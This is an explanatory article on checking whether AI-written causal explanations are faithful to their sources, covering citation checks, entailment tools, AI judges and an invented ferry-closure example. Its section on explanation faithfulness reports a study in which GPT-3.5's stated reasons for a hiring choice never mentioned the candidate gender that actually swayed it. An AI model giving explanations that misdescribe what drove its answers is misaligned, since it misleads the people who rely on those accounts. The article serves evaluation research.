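# Checking whether an AI's causal explanation is faithful to its sources

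## What makes a causal explanation faithful to its sources?

A causal explanation answers a "why" question by claiming that some events caused others or helped cause them. AI systems now write such explanations from documents they have just read, usually with citations. An explanation is faithful to its sources when they report the events it names, they support its causal links as firmly as it states them, and each cited document supports the claim it is cited for. A faithful explanation can still be false, because it may accurately repeat a mistake in its sources.

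The question is most pressing for deep research systems, which search for sources, read them and write a long cited report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure. Given a question, the system can search the web, fetch a page or stop. A language model then writes the report from the question and the fetched pages. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer commercial versions. According to *SurveyWeave* (2026), their reports typically draw on dozens of web pages.

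Two of the errors that Yu and colleagues list for these systems matter most for causal answers. The first is overlooking a conflict between sources, or relying on whichever source the system encountered early. The second is filling a gap in the evidence with something from the system's training. Neither error is necessarily visible in the answer. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that once reports are easy to produce, the hard part is tracing which passage supports which sentence, what the system ignored and where the evidence conflicts. They partly blame how the systems find sources. A search by similarity of meaning brings up papers that mention a treatment and a symptom, whether those papers show that the treatment works, show that it fails, or study something else, so a cited paper can be on the right topic without supporting the causal claim.

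### An invented case: the ferry that closed

The following case is invented. A ferry service closes, and someone asks an AI system why. The system has six documents.

- Document 1: a new maintenance contractor started in January, and breakdowns rose in February.
- Document 2: income fell from January to May.
- Document 3: the union blames staff cuts for the lost passengers.
- Document 4: the operator says that lost income forced the closure.
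- Document 5: a reprint of document 1.
- Document 6: the regulator could not determine the cause of the breakdowns.

The system answers that the contractor caused the breakdowns, citing documents 1 and 5. It adds that the breakdowns drove passengers away and cut income, citing documents 1 and 2, and that the lost income forced the closure, citing document 4.

To decide whether to rely on this answer, a reader has to find out whether the documents support each causal link, what the answer left out, and whether a citation check, which compares each statement with the documents cited for it, would reveal any errors.

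### What there is to check

Two philosophical accounts of explanation are useful to an evaluator. Van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, held that an explanation is an answer, so a theory of explanation must be a theory of why-questions. David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The causal history of a ferry closure includes the price of diesel and the decision to build the ferry, and no answer covers all of it. An incomplete answer can therefore be faithful, and an evaluator who objects to an omission needs a reason to think it matters.

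The events are the easiest part of an explanation to check. The contractor's start, the breakdowns, the fall in income and the closure each have a date or a figure that a reader can look up.

A causal link between two events can be wrong even when the statements about both events are true. The ferry answer has four such links, because its middle statement links breakdowns to lost passengers and lost passengers to lost income. The benchmark *CLEAR-3K* (2025) tests this kind of failure by giving a model an assertion and a reason, and asking whether the reason explains the assertion. In many of the pairs, both statements are true and on the same subject, but the reason does not explain the assertion. The language models in that study relied on similarity of meaning as a proxy for causation.

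It also matters whether a causal link is general or particular. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026), a survey of research on causality in text, distinguishes the general relation that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer from the particular claim that smoking caused one patient's cancer. Similarly, bad maintenance is a general cause of breakdowns, but showing that it caused this ferry's breakdown requires evidence about this ferry.

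A faithful explanation also gives each cause the same weight as its sources do. "Caused", "forced", "contributed to" and "may have played a part" are different claims, and a source can support the last without supporting the first. Zhao and colleagues treat estimating the strength of a cause as a separate ability from spotting a causal link and from describing the mechanism behind it. They report that models that do well on simple causal questions about a few sentences do much worse when they have to weigh several causes in a long text.

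The remaining part is how the AI's answer handles rival explanations, which are other answers to the same "why" question that the documents state or leave open. The AI can dismiss a rival, with or without grounds, or omit it. An omission is harder to catch because the answer has no sentence about the rival to check.

AI models may be prone to claiming causation that their sources don't support. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues describe a 2023 evaluation in which GPT models tended to identify causal relations where none existed. One possible reason is that writers mark causes with phrases such as "lead to" and "therefore" but seldom state that two events were unrelated. In later work covered by the survey, however, Qwen models made the opposite error, answering that there was insufficient information when the text contained enough to establish a cause.

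### Three properties that share one name

Researchers use the word "faithful" for more than one thing, and the senses come apart in practice.

When checking an answer against its sources, "faithful" means supported by the documents. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) contrasts this with factuality, which is agreement with the world. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the document given to the model lists 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the document.

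Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define faithfulness and correctness as separate criteria. An answer fails the faithfulness criterion if it contains any claim for which the reference text doesn't give sufficient evidence. It fails the correctness criterion only if the reference contradicts a claim, or if some specific claim, such as a name or a date, is false. An answer that stays within the reference passes both, and one that contradicts the reference or adds a false detail fails both. An answer that adds a true detail the reference lacks passes for correctness but fails for faithfulness.

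The notation also distinguishes a missing claim from a contradicted one. If R contradicts c, then R does not support c, but many unsupported claims are not contradicted. An unsupported "because" often goes uncontradicted, since writers rarely deny a causal link that nobody has yet proposed.

Suppose an inquiry proved next year that the ferry's contractor was to blame for the breakdowns. The first claim in the AI's answer would turn out to be true, but it would be no more faithful to the six documents than it is now.

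An explanation can also be called faithful when it matches what actually led the model to its answer. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. They then swapped the candidates' genders, changing nothing else, and the model chose the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender in either version.

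Matton and colleagues turned this into a measure. For each feature of the question, they estimate how much the model's answers shift when the feature changes and how often its explanations name that feature as an influence. They define faithfulness as the correlation between the two. This measure doesn't check explanations against documents. A system might settle on an answer from memory, then find six sources that fully support it. Its report would be faithful to the sources but would misdescribe how the system reached the answer. From here on, "faithful" alone means that the documents support the explanation.

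### Entailment checkers and AI judges

People can make these comparisons by hand, but this is slow, so most large evaluations use software. The software is based on entailment. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is true. An automatic entailment checker takes a text and a claim and estimates the probability that the text entails the claim, contradicts it, or is neutral, meaning it does neither. For example, a report that heavy rain fell on Saturday and that Saturday's match did not take place entails both of those facts, but it is neutral on whether the rain was the reason the match did not take place.

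Oukelmoun and colleagues built a checker that works on longer texts. A language model first breaks the answer into short claims. The program then cuts the source into pieces at five scales, from the whole document down to sixteenths, and a small entailment model compares each claim with every piece. Each claim's score is its highest probability of entailment in any piece minus its highest probability of contradiction in any piece. A score near zero means the source doesn't address the claim, and a negative score means the source contradicts it. The checker flags the whole answer if even one claim is contradicted. This design suits auditing, where one false statement may spoil a report, and it gives the auditor a passage to look at for each verdict.

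The other common tool is the AI judge, a language model that is given an answer, usually with its sources and some instructions, and grades it. A judge can handle paraphrase and long argument better than a small entailment model. But Oukelmoun and colleagues list several faults, including favoring its own output, inventing findings and giving verdicts that are hard to reproduce.

A less obvious weakness is that judges are sensitive to exactly what their instructions ask. Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers to short factual questions from three small language models and had people label them for correctness. Seven AI judges then graded the same answers under different instructions. One version asked whether the reference supported the answer, and another asked whether the answer was correct. On the 300 answers from Llama-3-8B, when the instructions asked about support, GPT-5.4 flagged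 110 answers that the human annotator had passed. When they asked about correctness, it flagged 20 such answers, and its agreement with the annotator, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.31 to 0.78. The same change made little difference for Claude Opus 4.7, which went from 27 such answers to 17 and from 0.71 to 0.76 in agreement.

Those 110 flags count as mistakes only because the human labels measured correctness. GPT-5.4's strictness may be better suited to checking an explanation against its sources, and Claude Opus 4.7 may have passed true statements that the reference did not contain. The experiment can't confirm this because nobody labelled whether the reference supported each answer. But it shows that two strong models can apply the same instructions differently, so an evaluator checking faithfulness has to state explicitly that a true but unsupported claim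 fails.

### Why this rather than what?

Before anyone grades an answer, they need to settle what the question was. Someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks are where the money is. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) point out in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* that he explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. The questioner had wanted to know why he robbed banks at all.

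A "why" question nearly always carries such a contrast, and the alternative in it is called the foil. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton uses the example of a famine in India, which a peasant there explains by the drought and a World Health Organization official explains by the government's failure to stock enough food. Both can be right because they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves explain why the famine happened in India rather than in other countries.

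Lipton proposes that a good answer cites a cause that made the difference between the event and the foil. Often this is a cause that was present where the event happened and had no counterpart where it did not. So the drought does not explain why India rather than another country had a famine if the other country had a drought too. Lipton concedes that the account is incomplete. It does not yet settle what to do when several differences operate at once, as they normally do in real events.

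Two answers to the same "why" question can name different causes and both be supported by the documents, so disagreement with a model answer does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful. The explanation may address a different contrast. Someone who asks why the ferry closed may want to know why it closed instead of continuing at a loss, why it closed this year instead of last year, or why it closed when the ferry across the bay did not. Answering the last question requires evidence about the other ferry, and the six documents contain none.

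Besch and Gerstenberg studied how well people and models guess the contrast when nobody states it. They wrote 15 short scenes, three versions each of five situations. In one of them, Sally opens a window in a hot room, and a questioner asks why. The questioner might mean why she opened the window rather than turning on the air conditioning, or why Sally opened it rather than somebody else. About 50 people chose the contrast they thought the questioner had in mind. Three other groups of about 50 saw the same scenes. One group judged what might happen next, another judged which alternative was closest to what happened, and the third judged what could have happened instead.

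Judgements of what could have happened instead correlated most strongly with the contrast people chose (0.82), followed by closeness (0.62) and prior expectation (0.58). Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people work out the contrast in hindsight: they learn what happened, then ask themselves what the questioner would have found surprising about it.

Four language models took the same test. Llama-3.1-70B matched the most popular human choice in 12 of the 15 scenes, GPT-5.2 in 10, and Mistral-7B in 6. Qwen2.5-7B matched it in 5, the number expected from guessing among three options. Even for the two better models, judgments about what could have happened instead did not reliably predict which contrast they picked. The test was small, with ready-made options and questions only about people's actions, and the newest model dates from 2025. Still, Besch and Gerstenberg suggest a remedy that takes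 almost no effort, which is to write the contrast into the question. For example, asking why the ferry closed this year rather than last removes one source of disagreement before the grading starts.

### Direct causes and background conditions

The contrast also determines which factors count as causes. A fire needs both a spark and oxygen, but people ordinarily explain it by the spark alone. Oxygen is a background condition, something the fire needs but that nobody would give as the explanation.

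Philosophers disagree about whether anything in the world corresponds to this division, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* sets out the main positions. John Stuart Mill thought that people pick "the cause" from among the conditions capriciously. But the legal scholars Hart and Honoré observed that lawyers, historians and everybody else make the same choice about the fire, and proposed that people single out what is abnormal or what someone did deliberately. A third view reconciles the two by holding that the choice looks capricious until we know which contrast the speaker has in mind, and is then predictable. For example, in a laboratory that normally keeps oxygen out, a fire might well be due to the oxygen.

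Which cause people cite also depends on how the causes combine. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), a growing body of experiments indicates that speakers cite the abnormal cause when an event needed two causes together, and the normal one when either would have been enough. Sources written by people presumably follow the same pattern. A journalist who writes "because" has already picked one cause out of several for readers with a particular question in mind, and an AI system that copies the explanation repeats that selection.

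*SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which AI systems get about 20 documents on each topic and have to pick the direct causes of an event from four options. In its example of a severe flood, the documents mention both prolonged heavy rain and global warming, and the task counts the rain as the direct cause and the warming as background. That rule is reasonable for explaining why the region flooded this week, but warming might better explain why it floods more often than it used to.

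Presenting a background condition as the main cause is therefore a different mistake from inventing a link. The documents may well connect warming with the flood without supporting the claim that warming was the main cause. The phrase "the cause" needs special care because it suggests that there was only one. Of the competition's published training and development questions, 44% had more than one correct answer, so an answer key that allows exactly one cause will mark some faithful explanations as wrong. Human readers also don't agree closely on what counts as a cause. When three annotators sorted pairs of events into no direct causal relation, a moderate one or a strong one, their agreement was 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

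## How do you check the "because" and not only the facts?

The dates and figures in the ferry answer are all correct, but some of its causal links are faulty. *A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization* (2026) calls this kind of fault relation-level hallucination. To catch it, an evaluator has to check the links separately from the events.

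### Listing and grading the links

The evaluator starts by rewriting the answer as a list of causal links. Each entry gives the cause, the effect, the strength of the claim, and who is credited with it. The entry for Document 4 would be "lost income; closure; forced; the operator". The AI's entry for the same link would have an empty last field, because the AI stated the link as fact.

*Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan et al., 2026) gives rules for marking causal links in text, and most also apply to checking AI answers. "A causes B and C" counts as two links. The cause and the effect must both be identifiable, so "It causes..." doesn't count if it's unclear what "it" refers to. The rules also exclude reported claims, such as "Scientists believe X causes Y", but an evaluator of AI answers should include them. Many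 causal claims in documents are somebody's opinion, and the evaluator needs to know whether the answer presented them as opinion.

A language model can draft the list of causal links, but it may miss some. Anuyah and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The best model at detecting whether a text contained a causal link averaged 50%, and its score fell to 34% when the link spanned more than one sentence and no word such as "because" marked it. The best model at extracting the cause and the effect averaged 47%. Today's leading models are much stronger, but a person should still read the answer for missing links, because links left off the list won't be graded.

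Next, the evaluator looks for passages that bear on each link. This means searching all the documents the system had, including those it didn't cite, for anything that asserts the link, casts doubt on it or offers another cause for the same effect. Then each link gets one of four grades:

- Stated: a document asserts the link at least as strongly as the answer does.
- Derivable: no document asserts the link, but it follows from what the documents report plus a premise that hardly anyone would dispute.
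- Stretched: the documents offer some support, but only for a weaker or narrower claim.
- Absent: the documents report the two events at most, and nothing in them connects the two.

ReCITE, a benchmark described later, uses similar grades. Even the best grade, "stated", shows only that someone made the claim. Causal Map, which makes software for charting the causal claims people make in interviews and reports, treats drawing warranted conclusions from the collected claims as a separate step with its own quality checks.

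### Scoring the ferry answer

| Causal link in the answer | What the documents contain | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor caused the breakdowns | Breakdowns rose a month after the contractor started (document 1). The regulator could not determine the cause (document 6). | Stretched |
| The breakdowns drove passengers away | Nothing in support. The union blames staff cuts (document 3). | Absent |
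| Losing passengers cut income | No document makes the connection, but passengers pay fares. | Derivable |
| Lost income forced the closure | The operator says so (document 4). | Stated, by the operator |

All the events pass the factual check, although the loss of passengers appears only in document 3, which the answer doesn't cite. The documents present only the last of the four links as causal. That claim comes from someone speaking for the operator, which may prefer to blame its finances rather than its management. The AI dropped the attribution and presented the claim as fact.

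Reporting the grades is better than turning them into a percentage, because "one in four" (or "two in four" if derivable links count) would hide where the problem is. Here the failures come at the start of the chain, so the answer has no good grounds for tracing the closure back to the contractor, even if the later links are sound.

A faithful answer from the same documents might read: "The operator says that lost income forced the closure. The union blames staff cuts for the loss of passengers. Breakdowns rose after a new contractor started, but the regulator could not determine why." This answer is less satisfying to read, but the documents support every claim in it.

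### How links fail when the events are right

The claim about the contractor infers a cause from the order of events. Poor work by the contractor could explain why breakdowns rose in February, but so could old boats or stormy weather. The order of events rules out only causes that came after the rise.

Yet readers accept some causal links when the text gives only a sequence of events. Anuyah and colleagues include "The patient has an infection. His temperature rose." among their causal examples. "A new contractor started. Breakdowns rose." has the same grammatical form. We accept that the infection caused the fever because we already know that infections cause fevers, whereas a change of contractor has no such reliable effect on breakdowns. An evaluator therefore can't grade this kind of link from the wording alone, and has to ask what background knowledge it relies on.

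Correlation can also be mistaken for causation. Anuyah and colleagues count "The article links coffee to longevity" as not truly causal, despite the word "links". People who drink coffee may live longer for other reasons. If a seventh document showed that passenger numbers dipped in every month with many breakdowns, bad weather could still explain both. An evaluator also can't assume that a larger model will be better at rejecting such links. In the *CLEAR-3K* tests of 21 models, the smaller ones rejected too many genuine explanations and the larger ones accepted too many. None reached 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

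An explanation can also reverse cause and effect. Income began to fall in January, according to Document 2, but breakdowns rose only in February. Falling income may have caused the breakdowns by leading the operator to skimp on maintenance. A reversal is hard to spot because both versions name the same events in nearly the same words. *InFi-Check* (2026), which tests fact-checking models, includes a category of artificial errors made by reversing a logical relationship.

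In other cases the link is real but the answer overstates it. For example, a source's "may have contributed to" becomes "caused", a problem that recurs in AI summaries of scientific papers. The checklist for AI judges in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes questions about whether a summary turns speculation into fact or exaggerates the certainty of a finding. Changing "may have" to "caused" deserves a penalty, but the evaluator shouldn't be too strict about changing "led to" to "caused", which barely alters the claim.

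### Opinions that turn into facts

An answer can also repeat somebody's opinion without saying whose it is, as with the operator's claim about lost income. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a framework for evaluating summaries of conversations, calls this error "viewpoint distortion", where the summary presents whatever the speakers said as fact. If a speaker was mistaken, leaving out the attribution turns an accurate report of the mistake into a false claim.

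Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found this error in tools that journalists use. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. In July and August 2025 they put five questions to ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from a user's documents and cites them. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to a point-by-point request about one court case, with page numbers. Each tool answered from sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100. One of the researchers checked the resulting 40 answers sentence by sentence.

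Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Errors clustered within answers, with an average of four in each flawed Gemini answer. Several involved made-up quotations, but most were unsupported interpretations rather than wrong names or numbers. One tool presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok. Sometimes a tool hedged with "is seen as" without saying who held that view. One of the most serious errors was causal. ChatGPT presented a possible ban as American lawmakers' response in kind to Chinese policy, but the document it cited did not contain that idea.

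These percentages are rough because they come from one annotator, one topic and 40 answers. Hagar and colleagues also don't give a separate count of lost attributions. The difference between tools could come from how each handles documents rather than from the underlying models. The more useful result is that all three tools made the same kinds of error. NotebookLM sometimes dropped attributions even though it provides citations, so a link to the right document does not guarantee that the answer credits an opinion to the person who holds it. Hagar and colleagues advise journalists to ask who made each claim, and whether the document makes the argument or only mentions the topic.

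### Chains joined across documents

An AI system that reads many documents can join a causal link from one document to a causal link from another, making a chain that neither contains. Causal Map's *The transitivity trap* (2025) explains how this can go wrong. Suppose a pig farmer reports that a grant to compensate for pig disease left him with more cash, and a wheat farmer reports that having more cash led him to buy more seed. We can't conclude that pig-disease grants lead people to buy seed, because the first link holds for pig farmers and the second for wheat farmers. The joined link holds at most where the two contexts overlap, among people who farm both pigs and wheat.

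Contexts can also differ in time. Suppose that doing well in year 13 improves a child's academic self-image, and that a better self-image helps the child do better in year 9. Both can be true of the same child, but joining them into one causal chain would imply that a later school year affects an earlier one.

The term that two links share also has to mean the same thing in both. In another of Causal Map's examples, a frog reasons that salad is good for its health and that health makes it a faster sprinter, so eating salad should make it faster. But "health" means freedom from scurvy in the first claim and fitness in the second. Causal Map suggests that this "identity trap", using one label for two things, may be the more fundamental problem.

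Researchers who build causal chains by computer have found the same faults and given them other names. *ReCo* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes "scene drift", where two links don't belong to the same situation. In its example, a chain leads from a dispute to a red card, but the dispute took place in a video game and red cards belong to football matches. The paper also describes a "threshold effect", where the cause produces too little of the middle event to bring about the final one. For example, swimming in the sea makes people swallow salt water, and swallowing salt water causes dehydration, but a swimmer swallows tens of milliliters and dehydration takes hundreds.

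These faults are common. Xiong and colleagues searched two databases of cause-and-effect pairs for chains of five events, then had three annotators mark where each chain first broke and why. Judging by the numbers of examples in their data, 43% of the 1,400 English chains and 52% of the 2,911 Chinese chains had broken by the fourth event. The annotators agreed fairly well, scoring 0.76 on the English chains and 0.78 on the Chinese, which suggests that people can apply the test consistently once they know what to look for.

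Models have had more trouble with questions that include a faulty causal chain. *Com²* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions, written by a language model, about the long-term results of an event. One of the wrong options was the end of a faulty chain. GPT-4o answered 48% of these questions correctly, compared with 81% of those built on a single sound chain. Newer models may do better, and the questions test common sense rather than reading. But a system that joins causal links across documents also risks accepting a faulty chain.

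The ferry answer joins two documents in this way at the word "income". Document 2 covers January to May, while the operator in document 4 might mean losses over several years, or a subsidy that ended. If so, the documents describe different losses and don't support the causal chain. There could also be a threshold problem, because a few breakdowns might put off some passengers without costing enough to close a ferry. The six documents don't settle either question.

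Confidence also falls with each uncertain link in a causal chain. If an evaluator is 80% confident in each of four links, and the doubts are unrelated, confidence in the whole chain is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

Even when one person describes a whole chain, Causal Map recommends asking them at the end whether it was all part of the same mechanism. An evaluator working from documents can instead look for a passage that directly connects the two ends of the chain. In the ferry case, no passage connects the contractor to the closure.

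### Why a reprint adds nothing

The AI cites documents 1 and 5 for its claim about the contractor, but document 5 is a reprint of document 1. It would repeat any error in document 1, so citing it adds no independent support.

Suppose a newspaper would blame the contractor with probability 0.8 if the contractor was at fault and 0.2 if not. An article blaming the contractor then multiplies the odds that the contractor was at fault by 0.8/0.2, which is 4. If a second, equally reliable newspaper investigates independently and reaches the same conclusion, the odds go up by another factor of 4, making 16 in all. A reprint of the first article leaves the odds unchanged, because its appearance depends on that article and not on what happened to the boats.

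In the ferry case, even an independent second report might not help much. Document 1 gives only the order of events, so a second newspaper that confirmed it would make us surer of the dates but not of the causal link.

Partial copying is harder to detect than a reprint. Two articles may have different authors and wording but rely on the same press release or official. The evaluator can look for shared phrases, mistakes and informants, and should then count the separate origins of a claim rather than the documents that repeat it.

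### Do inferred links count as support?

People who design these checks disagree about whether to accept causal links that no source states. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), an AI judge may mark a sentence faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and must mark it unfaithful if in doubt. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for summaries of novels, is much more lenient. Its criteria allow reasonable inference and accept a cause that the summary adds if the context makes it coherent, but they still count reversed causes, substituted causes and forced connections between unrelated events as errors.

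The ferry answer's claim about the contractor would fail the strict rule but might well pass the lenient one, since the story is coherent. The rules differ partly because of the material. Novelists often put two events side by side so that readers will connect them, but real events can happen in the same month by coincidence, so a rule that suits novels may be too lenient for news reports.

There is still a good argument for allowing inference, because someone who asks a system to read many documents often wants it to put together things that no single author knew. Causal Map describes its own method as useful partly because it can reveal connections that no single source provided. A checker that rejected every unstated link would also reject good syntheses.

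Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous*, argue that some summary sentences are neither clearly faithful nor clearly unfaithful, because reasonable readings lead to opposite verdicts. One of the 16 types of ambiguity in their taxonomy covers causal relationships that a summary infers but the source does not state. In their example, a city's annual report lists a shortage of downtown parking under "Challenges" and a new parking garage under "Future Plans". The summary claims that the city is building the garage because of the shortage. They classify this sentence as ambiguous because the report does not state that connection.

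Linguists then applied the taxonomy to 770 sentences from meeting summaries, and 131 (17%) were ambiguous in the final labels. Agreement on whether a sentence was ambiguous was about 0.40 at first and rose to 0.73 after two experts reviewed the labels. The type that includes unstated causes came up three times, compared with 29 cases of deduction and 30 of common-sense inference. Unstated causes may have been rare in these summaries, or annotators may have put some of them under the other two types. When Koupaee and colleagues removed the ambiguous sentences, AI evaluators agreed more closely with the human labels, so some of the evaluators' apparent mistakes had been disagreements about what to allow.

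When a causal link is ambiguous, writing down the missing premise usually helps the evaluator reach a verdict. The garage sentence needs the premise that a city that complains of a parking shortage and then builds a garage is responding to the shortage. Most people would accept that, so the link is derivable. The contractor claim needs the premise that a new contractor is the most likely reason for a rise in breakdowns, but the regulator looked into the rise and could not conclude that.

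*HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that writes out such premises. GPT-4o splits a summary into claims and sorts them into two types. "Extractive" claims are those that a passage directly supports or refutes, and two small models compare them with the source. For "inferential" claims, which need reasoning, the language model lists supporting facts from the source, adds elementary background knowledge if necessary, and sets out the argument in numbered steps that it then checks one by one. In a published example, the claim is that SriLankan Airlines flies only Airbus planes apart from a discontinued air taxi service. The checker confirms that the taxi service ended, finds nothing about the rest of the fleet, and concludes that the source doesn't support the claim.

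HalluTree averaged 74.6% accuracy across five sets of summaries and claims, with supported and unsupported items weighted equally. The average fell to 67.2% when Oomen and colleagues sent every claim down the extractive path, and to 72.6% when they sent every claim down the inferential path. Bespoke-MiniCheck, a specialized checker that doesn't write out its reasoning, did slightly better than any of these, at 76.1%.

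The separate path for inferences may not explain the gain. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, where only 2% of the claims were inferential, treating every claim as extractive lowered performance by 10 points. On a set drawn from Wikipedia, where 58% were inferential, it lowered performance by less than 4. This may be because HalluTree normally skips opinions and general background statements, while the simplified version had to check them too. The results also don't separate causal claims from other inferences.

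For causal links, HalluTree's instructions for the inferential path are a bigger concern. They tell the model not to be pedantic and to reject only clearly refutable claims, mainly contradictions and completely unfounded statements. An unsupported "because" is often neither, since no document contradicts it and the events it connects are real. An evaluator can keep the separate path but reverse its default, rejecting an inferred link unless every premise is in the documents or beyond serious dispute.

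## Do citation checks catch unsupported causal claims?

Evaluators usually run an automated citation check rather than grade every causal link themselves. The check can catch an unsupported causal claim only if the checker receives the claim intact and tests all of it. Several common designs fail to meet one of these conditions.

### How a citation check works

A typical check has four steps:

1. Split the answer into statements, usually sentences, and set aside those that need no citation, such as "Here is an overview".
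2. Pair each statement with the documents cited for it.
3. Ask an entailment checker or an AI judge whether those documents support the statement.
4. Turn the verdicts into two scores, citation recall and citation precision.

Citation recall measures how much of the answer has proper support, and citation precision measures how many of the citations are any good:

citation recall = statements that their cited sources fully support ÷ statements that need a citation

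citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

An answer can have high citation precision but low citation recall. If it makes 100 claims and gives a single, correct citation, its precision is 100% and its recall is 1%.

The ferry answer has three statements and five citations. A strict judge would accept only the last statement, because document 4 reports that lost income forced the closure. That gives a recall of 1/3 and a precision of 1/5. A lenient judge that accepts partial support might pass all three statements and all five citations, which gives 100% on both. Neither judge would likely notice that the answer repeats the operator's claim without attributing it to the operator.

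People have audited citations in medical journals by hand since at least 1985, according to *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In one notorious case, other writers widely cited a 1980 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of addiction. The letter was real, but it did not support the claim. Automated citation checkers borrowed their design from fact-checking software, which retrieves evidence and then classifies the claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard measure of citation recall for AI answers to a 2023 paper by Gao and colleagues on getting language models to cite their sources.

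A simpler check tests only whether the cited page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) estimates that 3 to 13% of the web addresses cited by ten commercial systems never existed. A page that exists may still not support the claim, and even if it does, the system may have attached it after writing the sentence.

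### Where the "because" gets lost

None of the six documents supports the second link in the ferry answer, that the breakdowns drove passengers away. Whether a citation check catches this depends on how the check splits sentences and combines documents, and on what it counts as support.

Many checkers split sentences into smaller "atomic" facts, because short claims are easier to verify. The second link might become "There were breakdowns" and "The ferry lost passengers". Document 1 supports the first claim. Neither of the cited documents mentions passengers, so the check flags the second claim as missing a citation, but it doesn't detect that the causal link is unsupported. If the system then cites document 3, which mentions the lost passengers, both claims pass. But document 3 attributes the loss to staff cuts, so the answer's score has gone up even though it now cites a source that contradicts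 its explanation.

A long summary sentence can be split into shorter ones without losing its causal claim. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, trained a model to do this splitting. In one of their examples, the airline Lufthansa was taking legal action against a pilots' strike that could lead to the cancellation of more than 1,000 flights. The model produced one sentence about the legal action and another saying that the strike could lead to the cancellations, which kept the cause, the verb and the effect together. Splitting raised the checker's score on summaries of chemistry papers from 54 to 59, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, but lowered it on news summaries from 76 to 73. Those scores cover all kinds of error, so they don't show how splitting affected causal claims in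 particular.

Some checks pool the cited documents into one long text, which is reasonable when a statement draws on several sources. But documents 1 and 3 together contain both the breakdowns and the lost passengers, and an AI judge may infer a causal link that neither document states. Testing each document separately avoids this, though it also rejects legitimate statements that need two documents.

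A citation check can also define support too loosely. Hirsch and colleagues use a judge prompt, adapted from earlier work, that counts a statement as fully supported when the documents support "most information" in it. A sentence with three correct facts and an invented causal link could meet that standard. A strict check would keep the sentence whole and test whether the documents support everything in it, including the stated relation between the events. The second link should fail that check whether or not it pools the documents.

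### An audit of nine AI search systems

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, September 2025) is one of the broadest audits of cited answers. Participants in a usability study had identified 16 common failings of AI search tools, which *DeepTRACE* turned into eight automatic measures. It then tested nine public systems, a mix of ordinary AI search engines and deep research systems, on 303 questions. Of these, 168 were debate questions from the website ProCon, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed the other 135.

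The audit builds two grids for each answer, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In the citation matrix, a cell contains 1 if the statement cites the source. In the support matrix, a cell contains 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the answer cites it. An AI judge fills in the support matrix by comparing one sentence with one document at a time. The eight measures are:

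- One-sided answers: the share of answers to debate questions that don't include statements on both sides.
- Overconfident answers: the share that are one-sided and also score 5 out of 5 for confident language.
- Relevant statements: the share of statements that help to answer the question.
- Uncited sources: the share of listed sources that the answer never cites.
- Unsupported statements: the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports.
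- Source necessity: the share of listed sources that the answer needs in order to support its statements, with redundant ones removed.
- Citation accuracy: the share of citations whose source supports the statement, which is the same as citation precision.
- Citation thoroughness: of all the cases where a source supports a statement, the share that the answer cites.

If C is the citation matrix and F the support matrix, and C × F multiplies them cell by cell, then:

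citation accuracy = sum of (C × F) ÷ sum of C

citation thoroughness = sum of (C × F) ÷ sum of F

A strict judge finds that only one of the ferry answer's five citations supports the claim it is attached to, and that no other source supports any claim in the answer. The answer's accuracy is therefore 1/5 and its thoroughness is 1/1, so an answer can get a perfect score for thoroughness even when it is mostly unsupported. The measure of uncited sources is more revealing here, because the two documents the answer never cites, the union's statement and the regulator's finding, are the two that count against its explanation.

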